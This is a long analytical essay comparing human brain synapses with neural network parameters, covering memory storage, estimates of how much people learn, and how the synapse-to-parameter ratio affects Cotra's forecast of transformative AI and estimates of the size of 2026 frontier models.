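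Tee and Taylor (2021), in *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?*, count this as evidence against synaptic storage. However, the MIT team found a better candidate than molecules in the pattern of connections between neurons. The labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to neurons in CA3, the next part of the hippocampus, if those neurons had been active during learning. The drug had not affected this preference. The team suggested that this pattern holds the memory, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues reach it. On this account, the light worked because it activated the right neurons directly.

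The memory would then still be stored in synapses, in the pattern of which neurons connect to each other, and the earlier estimates of about 3 to 4 bits per synapse for wiring already account for this. The experiment also doesn't rule out storage in synaptic strength. The team measured strengthening at synapses coming into the dentate gyrus, but the connections that survived were those from the dentate gyrus to CA3. For those, the team reported how often neurons were connected, not whether learning had strengthened the connections.

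### Astrocytes

A single astrocyte can touch a million synapses through its many fine branches, called processes. The processes respond to neurotransmitter with a rise in calcium, and they can release chemicals that affect the synapses. In 2025 Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov published a mathematical model of how this could support memory.

Their model has N neurons, a synapse between each pair and an astrocyte process at each synapse. The processes influence one another through the inside of the astrocyte. The learned quantities are the strengths of these influences, with T_ijkl linking the process at the synapse between neurons i and j to the one between neurons k and l. If ξ_i^μ is the state of neuron i in memory μ, one way to store a set of memories is

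T_ijkl = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_k^μ ξ_l^μ

Kozachkov and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, a quantity they call energy can only fall as the network runs. The network therefore settles into a stable state, which can be a stored memory. With the rule above, the number of memories can grow with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons allows eight times as many memories. In Hopfield's network, the number of memories grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

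The extra capacity requires many more learned quantities. N³ memories of N bits each contain N⁴ bits in total, and the model has about N⁴ links between processes, so the storage per link stays roughly constant as N grows. With 100 neurons, the model would have about 100 million links alongside 10,000 synapses. A real astrocyte could hardly adjust a separate link between every pair of its processes, though it might adjust links between neighbours.

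Nobody has shown in an animal that experience sets these links individually or that they last as long as a memory, but experiments suggest that astrocytes take part in memory. In 2024 Benjamin Deneen's group at Baylor College of Medicine reported that reactivating astrocytes that had been active during learning could trigger recall in mice. In 2025 Jun Nagai's group at RIKEN found that a frightening experience increased astrocytes' receptors for noradrenaline for about a day, and that interfering with the astrocytes' later response made the memory less stable. Both results could also occur if astrocytes control how well neurons store and recall memories but don't hold the details themselves.

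### How many variables each would add

These possibilities have very different effects on a count of learned variables. The table uses 3 × 10^14 synapses and 86 billion neurons, the neuron count Tee and Taylor give for the human brain.

| Possible memory | Assumption | Added variables per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Duration inside a neuron | one per neuron | 0.0003 |
| Excitability | three variables per neuron | 0.0009 |
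| Astrocyte processes | one variable at every synapse | 1 |
| Links between processes | six neighbours for each process | 3 |
| Nucleotide strands | 1,000 nucleotides per neuron | 0.3 |
| Nucleotide strands | 1,000,000 nucleotides per neuron | 290 |

Learned excitability would add little to the parameter count, since even ten such variables per neuron would equal only 0.3% of the synapse count. A learned duration would also add little if each neuron had one. If every synapse had its own, as in Mandwal and colleagues' model, the number of learned variables could double, but there is evidence for such timing only in Purkinje cells.

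The figure of 1 for astrocyte processes is probably too high even if they store memories, because some synapses have no astrocyte process beside them and neighbouring processes may share a calcium signal. The figure for links is six divided by two because each link joins two processes.

There is no agreed upper limit on how much information a neuron could store in molecules. A million nucleotides would be a tiny fraction of the human genome, so a neuron has room for them. But this is only a measure of capacity, and no experiment has found a neuron storing what it learns in a nucleotide sequence. This possibility alone does not justify multiplying the parameter count by hundreds.

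### The case for synapses

The main advantage of storing memories in synapses is that each memory can be specific to particular inputs. A neuron with 7,000 inputs can learn to respond to one of them by strengthening a single synapse, whereas raising the neuron's excitability would change its response to all 7,000. A memory molecule in the cell body would also affect the response to every input unless something linked it to a particular one, and that link would probably have to be stored at the synapse.

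There is also direct evidence that changing synapses changes memory. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues trained rats to fear light stimulation of a pathway into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Weakening the synapses in that pathway removed the fear response, and strengthening them again brought it back. This result is hard to explain if synaptic changes merely accompany learning, although weakening the synapses might have blocked access to a memory stored elsewhere.

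The timing of synaptic strengthening also fits that of memory. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* notes that short-term memory and the early stage of strengthening both last one or two hours, while long-term memory and the later stage both need new proteins and can last much longer. *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), whose contributors included Ryan and Tonegawa, describes a consensus that memories lie in groups of synapses.

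The most serious objection is that synapses may not last long enough to store lifelong memories. Tee and Taylor cite evidence that dendritic spines appear and disappear even when an animal isn't learning, while motor skills can last a lifetime. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* puts the half-lives of synaptic proteins at two to five days. But a synapse can keep its strength while replacing its proteins, and a network can keep a memory while losing some of its synapses. Most molecules inside a neuron, with the main exception of DNA, also need replacing, so storing memories there instead wouldn't automatically make them permanent.

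Tee and Taylor also describe experiments from the 1950s in which Beatrice Gelber seemed to train *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, to gather around a wire by lowering the wire whenever she added food. If she was right, a cell can learn without synapses. Brains may have kept some of that ability, but that wouldn't mean they use it for most memories.

The synaptic view seems much more likely to be right about most human memory, with Purkinje cells as a plausible exception. A few experiments could change that:

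- If researchers altered a molecule in a Purkinje cell trained at 200 milliseconds and its pause moved predictably to 300, they would have found where the duration is stored.
- If RNA from slugs trained to fear one smell made other slugs fear that smell and no other, and independent laboratories repeated the result, molecules would be a serious candidate for detailed memories.
- If changing the links inside an astrocyte removed one memory while leaving the nearby synapses and other memories intact, astrocytes would need to be in the count.
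- If copying only the wiring and synaptic strengths of a trained circuit into an untrained one reproduced the memory, there would be little need for any of these additions.

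## How much a person has learned, and why the brain may use more synapses than that

Even if synapses hold nearly all of the brain's memories, a person may never come close to filling them. A 32-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds. With 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range, they have 100,000 synapses for every second of life. To store even one bit in each, they would have to learn 100,000 bits a second, day and night. Most estimates of how fast people learn are between 2 and 100 bits a second, and a generous one is about 800.

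### What memory tests measure

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated how much people remember from test results rather than from synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer gathered experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took a test, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Often a second group took the test without having studied the material, which showed how much people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided by study time.

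Landauer estimated that people learn about 2 bits per second from every kind of material he studied. Over 70 years with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes. Landauer himself gave a round figure of 10^9 bits.

For pictures, Landauer imagined that the brain stores each one as a random code. Suppose someone has seen 2,500 pictures and kept 10 bits of each. There are only 1,024 possible codes, so about 91% of new pictures would match a stored code by accident and seem familiar. With 14 bits there are 16,384 codes, and only 14% of new pictures would seem familiar. How often people mistake new pictures for familiar ones can therefore be used to estimate how many bits they kept. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer's results ranged from 10 to 14 bits per item. A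 later large experiment gave 13.8 bits, and one with children aged four and six gave 10.4.

These tests set a minimum. A person who recognises a picture of a dog may also remember its colour and which way it was facing, but a test of only whether the picture is familiar can't detect that. Landauer also didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to his estimate, and Landauer replied. Merkle thought the figure was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

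Mollica and Piantadosi applied similar reasoning to language. They estimated that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about how the language works, or about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 12 million of those bits, the sounds of words for 400,000, and grammar for only about 700, so the total depends almost entirely on how much information a word's meaning contains. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each with a position in a space of 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension. Other assumptions gave totals from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. The totals exclude what people know about the world, which probably amounts to much more information than their knowledge of the language.

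### A lifetime at ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) instead set an upper limit on how much a person can have learned, based on how fast people can take in information and act on it. A fast typist copies two words per second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, since English is very predictable, that is 10 bits per second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second. In memory contests, one record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 5 bits per second, and another memorised a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second. Reading and recognising objects were somewhat faster, at roughly 30 to 50 bits per second.

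A person who learned 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or 4 gigabytes (GB). At the card champion's rate, the total would be 7 GB. The genome could add at most 0.8 GB. Zheng and Meister compare this with a synaptic capacity of 50 terabytes, which assumes 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each, and conclude that the brain has about 10,000 times more storage capacity than it needs. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, repeats the comparison and suggests that the brain may store the same information many times.

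However, the 10 bits per second measure performance on a task, not learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. The measurement would therefore miss a typist slowly learning to press more lightly. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the result "airtight" for conscious tasks, but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

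### What the senses deliver

The senses supply far more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell, which detects light, has a capacity of about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye could send 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this to 100 million bits per second or less before the signal reaches the optic nerve. Even 100 million bits per second would deliver 10^17 bits in 10^9 seconds, or 1,000 bits for each of 10^14 synapses.

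Most of this input is repetitive or irrelevant. Someone looking at a white wall keeps receiving signals from millions of cones, but after the first moment those signals contain almost nothing new. Neighbouring points in an image also tend to be similar. Other input is irrelevant to the task, such as the texture of the paper when a typist needs to know which letter comes next.

Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain learns a great deal from the images without the person noticing. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw lines within a range of orientations of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised, but even a kitten that learned the new range perfectly would have gained only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

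That is a fair count for the range of line angles, but images contain many other regularities. A face has two eyes above a nose, and a cup has a handle on its side. Artificial image generators often need a billion parameters or more to learn such patterns, even though they too learn only the statistics of images. So people probably learn more than a few bits from seeing, and quite possibly more than 10 bits per second.

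### Comparing a person with a language model

Some people estimate how much a person has learned by starting from a language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which might compress to about 100 GB without much loss. If it stores 100 times as much as one person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and everything else people write about, that person's knowledge of these subjects takes up 1 GB. If that knowledge fills about a tenth of the cortex and the rest is equally full, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB. With 10^14 synapses, this is roughly 0.001 bits per synapse. Learning 10 GB at 100 bits per second would take 25 years.

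The compression figure is reasonable, since 175 billion parameters would hold 79 GB at 3.6 bits each, the capacity measured in small models. The other two numbers are guesses. A critic might also object that the calculation assumes its own conclusion, that a model like GPT-3 already has room for everything human language ability requires.

A later version of the estimate raised the limit from 10 GB to 100 GB to allow for people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At 500,000 characters per book and one bit per character, that is 4.5 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.6 GB. Less efficient storage might take 3 GB, which is still below the original limit. Peek would have needed much more only if he remembered the pages as images, and Zheng and Meister find little evidence that anyone can do that. They point out that people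 with photographic memories should win every memory contest, yet the champions manage only about 10 bits per second. The 100 GB limit is therefore better seen as a safety margin than as a measurement.

The table converts the estimates for 3 × 10^14 synapses, using 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Estimate of stored content | Bits | Bits per synapse | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's memory tests | 10^9 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
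| 100 years at 10 bits per second | 3 × 10^10 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Language model comparison, 10 GB | 8 × 10^10 | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |
| The same with a wider margin, 100 GB | 8 × 10^11 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |

A model with this few parameters could hold what a person knows, but it might not be able to learn it from a person's experience. A network may also have learned far less than it has the capacity to hold. For example, a network with 10^11 parameters that started from random weights and was trained on a single word has learned almost nothing.

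### Copies in the visual cortex

One reason for the surplus may be that the brain can't reuse a synapse in several places, the way an image network reuses a small grid of weights across an image. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) notes that there is no evidence that neurons share exact weights. According to *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026), sharing would require distant synapses to keep identical values, and there is no known way to pass those values between them.

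If each patch of cortex must learn edge detection for itself, thousands of patches store nearly the same thing. Artificial networks built this way usually do worse than those that share weights. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, reduced the gap by adding sideways connections between neurons that should detect the same feature. The connections help these neurons learn to respond alike to identical inputs, and the networks came close to weight-sharing ones on ImageNet, a large test of image recognition.

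Zheng and Meister question whether the brain needs to learn each copy of a circuit separately. The human retina has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and genes set the connections between types, so changing one gene can alter the same circuit in thousands of places. Dopamine can also adjust connections across the whole retina at once. It is less clear that this argument applies to the cortex, where raising kittens in striped rooms changed their wiring.

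In both cases, many synapses add little stored content. But the visual areas make up only about 18 to 30% of the cortex, so removing all their synapses would reduce the total by a factor of 1.4 at most. Language models also apply the same weights to every word in a passage, but the brain can reuse its synapses in the same way because it hears or reads words one after another. Weight sharing therefore can't explain most of a thousandfold or greater surplus of synapses.

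### Storing and computing in the same place

A computer keeps a number in memory and can fetch it for any calculation. A synapse can't send its strength elsewhere and affects only the neuron it connects to. If the brain uses one piece of knowledge in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to hold that knowledge.

Suppose a child learns that a particular dog bites. That fact might affect which way the child walks, how a bark sounds to them and what they tell a friend. The brain could store the fact once and send a signal to all the neurons that use it, but those neurons would still need synapses to receive the signal. Whether this multiplies the synapse count by three or by 1,000 depends on how much the calculations that use the fact overlap, which nobody has measured.

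### Spare capacity and learning from few examples

A learner may also need more storage while it is learning than it needs to store what it has learned. An animal trying to work out which of 1,000 sounds predicts food could keep a separate weight for each sound and adjust them all as evidence comes in. Storing the answer takes only log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, but finding it this way takes 1,000 weights. Once the animal is sure, it could discard 999 of them. The brain may similarly keep track of a huge number of possible patterns, most of which never matter.

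In a conversation published by AIhub, Geoffrey Hinton treated each fixation, a brief pause of the eyes, as one training example for the brain. A person makes perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, so 10^14 synapses would be 10,000 per fixation. At the same ratio, a network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, would have about half a billion parameters. Hinton trained a network with that ratio, and it worked because it very quickly stopped making errors on the training images. In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, he adds that the noise from spikes might let the brain use a much bigger model than its data would otherwise support.

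Hinton's experiment is good evidence that a large surplus need not do harm, but it doesn't establish how many examples the surplus saves. For language models, the Chinchilla results give a rough answer. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their models' prediction error with

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so it could reach the same error with a third term of 0.246. That takes about 320 billion tokens, slightly less than a quarter of Chinchilla's. The constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the later replication, give a saving of seven or eight times.

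People learn from far less text than that. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without stopping would read about 10 billion words, less than 1% of Chinchilla's training text. If the formula holds, adding parameters alone can't close this gap in today's language models. The brain's learning method may benefit more from spare capacity, or the brain may learn quickly for other reasons, such as choosing what to look at and trying things out.

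Experiments on pruning, which removes weights from a network, also suggest that spare capacity helps mainly during learning. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned small image networks to at most 10 to 20% of their original size and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. The pruned networks then learned as well as the full ones. When given new random starting values, they learned more slowly and were less accurate. A large network may therefore be easier to train partly because it is more likely to contain a small network whose starting values happen to work well for training.

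Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, has 40% fewer parameters than the model it imitates but kept 97% of that model's performance on a set of language tests. Developers can also train a small model on much more data from the start. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama model could hold 3.6 GB, about as much as a person would acquire in a century at 10 bits per second.

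### Does a compact store cost more to use?

Some critics of the low estimates accept that a person has learned much less than the synapses could hold, but argue that this is the wrong comparison because a compact store takes more computation to use. For example, a small neural network can represent a three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of one point. A lookup table of the same scene takes much more memory but gives the answer in a few steps. If the brain also uses more storage to reduce computation, a machine would need a similarly large circuit to match it with as little computation, even if its knowledge could fit in a few gigabytes.

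Supporters of the low estimates answer that the brain should then get more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does, but they estimate that it gets less. They assume that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP per second, that a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar knowledge, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. A thought would then use 3 × 10^12 FLOP. They estimate that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one word, including a step of learning, which would make it ten times as efficient as the brain.

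This comparison is too uncertain to settle the matter. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for a training step, GPT-3 needs about 10^12 FLOP per word, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. If the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP per second, as the critics think possible, the brain has the advantage by about the same factor. It's also unclear whether producing one word is worth as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

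Recent models give better evidence that the trade-off is real. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developers accepted storing about 18 times as many parameters as the model uses per token in order to reduce computation. But DistilBERT is smaller and faster than the model it copies, so compression doesn't always require extra computation. The critics seem right that a good circuit can be much bigger than its knowledge requires, though this trade-off alone probably wouldn't make it thousands of times bigger.

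The two sides also partly address different questions. The 10 GB estimate was for running a finished system, which developers could shrink by pruning it, distilling it or rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Cotra's parameter count is for the model during training, when spare capacity may be most useful.

### How much of the surplus these reasons explain

If a person has learned 100 GB, the content would fit in about 2.2 × 10^11 parameters, and the brain has roughly 1,350 synapses for each of those parameters. The factors that could explain this excess and have some evidence behind them are 1.4 for copies in the visual cortex, perhaps 10 for capacity that pruning can remove, and 18 for storing information in a bulky form that is quick to use. Together they multiply to about 250. If a synapse holds 0.2 to 2 bits, compared with 3.6 for a parameter, the total rises to between 450 and 4,500.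 This accounts for the full 1,350 only if a synapse holds less than about 0.7 bits, and for a third of it if a synapse holds 2 bits.

Multiplying those factors overstates their combined effect, because they overlap. Pruning may remove some of the same weights that a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle, and noisy synapses may be part of the reason the brain needs duplicates. Even this product is smaller than the 13,500 synapses per parameter implied by 10 GB, and far smaller than the million or so implied by Landauer's 10^9 bits. Either the brain is wasteful in ways that artificial networks are not, or people have learned considerably more than memory tests detect. The second seems at least part of the answer, since those tests leave out most of what people learn by seeing and moving.

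## What each choice does to the parameter count and the forecast

Depending on what "equivalent" means, a brain with 10^14 synapses could correspond to a model with anywhere from 2.8 × 10^8 to 7 × 10^17 parameters. A tenfold change in the parameter count moves the date in Cotra's forecast by only about one to three years, because the computation available for training grows so fast.

### Parameter counts for the same brain

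The counts below are new calculations, not published estimates. They assume 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range, and use figures from earlier sections. The rows for storage and learned content also assume 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Assumption | What "equivalent" means | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter per synapse | same number of learned variables | 10^14 |
| Three to ten variables per synapse | same number of learned variables | 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 |
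| 4.7 bits per synapse | same storage capacity | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 1 bit per synapse | same storage capacity | 2.8 × 10^13 |
| 0.1 bits per synapse | same storage capacity | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| A person has learned 10^12 bits | room for the same content | 2.8 × 10^11 |
| A person has learned 10^11 bits | room for the same content | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| A person has learned 10^9 bits | room for the same content | 2.8 × 10^8 |
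| A separate deep network for every neuron | same response to incoming spikes | 7 × 10^17 |

With 3 × 10^14 synapses, every count would triple except the three for learned content, which don't depend on the number of synapses.

Ten variables per synapse is hard to justify, since the evidence on plasticity supported a range of 0.5 to 3. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, cites findings that could widen the range in both directions. Only about one in ten of a cortical neuron's excitatory synapses has a substantial effect on the cell body, while each spine has about ten unused axon contacts within reach. Counting only the strong synapses would give 10^13 parameters, and counting every place where a synapse could form would give about 10^15. But the weak synapses may belong in the count, since experience may be able to strengthen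 them, and unused places count only in a model that keeps a weight for every possible connection.

The total in the deep-network row depends mostly on which network is used to copy each neuron. The row uses the published network of 9.2 million parameters. Using the 8,000-parameter network from Spieler and colleagues instead would reduce the total to 6 × 10^14.

Most of these assumptions are alternatives, so multiplying their effects would be a mistake. Reducing the count for both low capacity and low content would count some of the same shortfall twice, because what a person has learned is part of what the synapses could hold. The figure of 0.1 bits measures how much a whole neuron can recall per synapse, so it already includes the effect of imprecise synaptic strengths. The deep network already includes whatever the dendrites compute. Multiplying its size by extra variables for the choice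 of dendritic branch would count the dendrites twice.

A few combinations make sense. If only half of the synapses can change and each holds one bit, a model needs 1.4 × 10^13 parameters to store as much as the brain. If each synapse has three one-bit variables, it needs 8.3 × 10^13.

### Training computation and dates

Cotra's formula for training computation is F × H × KP^α, where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds per data point, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. With H = 32 seconds, K = 40 and α = 0.8, as before, a model with 10^14 parameters needs 6.3 × 10^12 data points, or 2 × 10^14 subjective seconds of training. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that takes 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

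The next table compares this with two other rows, first with F fixed and then with F scaled in proportion to P. The last two columns show how much later or earlier such a training run would become affordable.

| Parameters (P) | FLOP per subjective second (F) | Training FLOP | If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | If it grows 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (one to one) | 10^16 | 2 × 10^30 | – | – |
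| 10^15 (ten variables) | 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 1.4 years later | 0.8 years later |
| 10^15 (ten variables) | 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 3.2 years later | 1.7 years later |
| 2.8 × 10^10 (10^11 bits learned) | 10^16 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 5.1 years earlier | 2.8 years earlier |
| 2.8 × 10^10 (10^11 bits learned) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 | 11.5 years earlier | 6.2 years earlier |

The value of K is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the differences in years. In a worked example about learning video games, Cotra used a K of 1,700 instead of 40, which would make every training run in the table need about 40 times as much compute.

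Whether F changes matters more. Extra learned variables needn't add arithmetic, so F could stay at 10^16 in the ten-variable case. If F stayed fixed for the small model, the model would perform about 360,000 FLOP per second per parameter, while Cotra took 1,000 as the most a typical network would perform. Letting F fall avoids that problem, but the model would then do 360 times less computation than her central estimate for the brain.

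Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is three times as much as the bottom row, the case that needs the least computation, requires, and PaLM did not transform the world. This counts against the combination of few parameters, little computation and a short horizon. It doesn't rule out the small parameter count alone, since a horizon of one year would raise the requirement to about 8 × 10^29 FLOP.

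*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, gives both growth rates for effective compute, which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. The forecast growth was 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. A tenfold increase takes log(10)/log(3.6) = 1.8 years at the forecast rate and about one year at the actual rate.

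Cotra assumed slower growth than 3.6-fold a year after 2025. In Epoch AI's summary, she expected spending on training to double every two years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three years. Together these multiply effective compute by about 2.4 to 2.6 a year, so a tenfold increase takes 2.4 to 2.7 years. She also capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Once spending reached that cap, each further tenfold increase would take about four years.

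These slower rates make the parameter count matter more, but the overall forecast would move less than the table suggests, because only 65% of its weight is on the three anchors that use 3 × 10^14 parameters.

### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

In Cotra's model, transformative AI had about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and concludes that the original forecast was about twenty years too late.

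The largest error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, so the same result took a third as much computation after a year. A forecast of 3.6-fold total annual growth, with 1.3-fold growth from algorithms, implies about 2.8-fold growth in computation. Computation actually grew 3.6-fold, which happens to match the forecast for total growth. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three-quarters of the error.

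Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the best network of 2019 could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the rate because image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear test, and she expected progress towards a transformative model to be slower. Later research found that the rate can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

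In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and found that correcting the growth rates brought the date forward to 2030. The growth rates alone can therefore explain the forecast's late date. But this result doesn't confirm the parameter count, because it is still a forecast and keeps the brain-based estimate of how much computation is needed.

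A wrong exchange rate between synapses and parameters could hardly have put the median at 2052 instead of 2030. To move it that far by changing only the parameter count, Cotra would have had to cut the count by roughly five to seven orders of magnitude, even if F fell with it. A cut at the upper end of that range would leave the model with fewer parameters than the genome anchor.

The review also argues that the choice of horizon mattered little, because the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude in any case. This seems too dismissive. Cotra's medians for short and long horizons were 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. Crossing that gap takes about 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold. The horizon therefore matters more than a tenfold change in the number of parameters per synapse.

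Astral Codex Ten rules out the shortest horizon because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But task length differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. She thought some skills learned with quick feedback might carry over to longer tasks, so a model that can work for a day may have needed much less than a day of experience per data point.

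Another criticism is that the forecast was too confident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra entered important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single values. If she had given each one a range, the forecast would have assigned a higher probability to early dates.

### How large the leading models are

If a model needs one parameter per synapse to match a person, it needs at least 10^14. The leading models of 2026 probably have between 10^12 and 10^13, though most of their developers don't publish the number.

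The best-documented example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that it was then the largest model whose weights anyone could download. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In People's Daily Online's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026), Moonshot AI says that more parameters "mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities", but it also credits better training methods for the model's performance.

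Grok 4.5 has a base of 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. Either could become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the parameter counts of models of undisclosed size from how many obscure facts they know. A model can't work out by reasoning what year a small university opened, so it has to store that fact. Li tested 93 models of known size on about 1,300 questions and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Using this relationship to estimate size from scores gives 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and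 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). These ranges are wide, and only two of the models used to fit the relationship had more than a trillion parameters.

The estimates also depend heavily on how one scores the answers. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. The original scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but if a model's total at any difficulty level was negative, it was set to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so made each further point of accuracy seem to require a larger increase in size. Benjamin and Lawrence removed this floor, along with 131 questions that were ambiguous or whose listed answers were wrong.

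They didn't claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size. A reader objected that removing the floor made the scores worse at predicting the size of known models. Li's revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, and its estimates of 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4 are roughly consistent with Musk's description of 6 trillion as double the size of those models, which implies 3 trillion each.

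Other people have guessed parameter counts from hardware, since a model is cheaper to run if it fits in the memory of one group of closely linked chips. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* used this reasoning to suggest 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos and 6 to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. These guesses are weaker evidence than Li's estimates, because a developer can choose a smaller model than the hardware allows.

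Most of these figures fall between 1.5 and 10 trillion. That is 10 to 70 times smaller than 10^14, and 30 to 200 times smaller than Cotra's 3 × 10^14.

### Whether a model needs 10^14 parameters

If one parameter counts as one synapse, Kimi K3 has less than 3% of the parameters it would need to match a human brain. Its parameter count is much closer to the number of synapses in a cat's brain (1.6 × 10^12 by LeCun's estimate) or a mouse's (about 10^12, a figure Cotra quotes). Yet Xinhua reports that Kimi K3's coding performance is comparable to Claude Fable 5's, and no cat or mouse can write software. A brain's synapse count is therefore a poor guide to which tasks a model of the same size can do.

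Models with a given number of parameters have also become more capable over time. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how parameter counts grew from 117 million in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then fell. GPT-4o, a frontier model in 2024, probably had only about 200 billion. Li notes that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

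Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found no clear improvement in newer models' recall of obscure facts compared with older models of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed this for the first version's data. A fixed exchange rate between synapses and parameters may therefore work for storing facts but not for skills, where better training keeps raising what each parameter can do.

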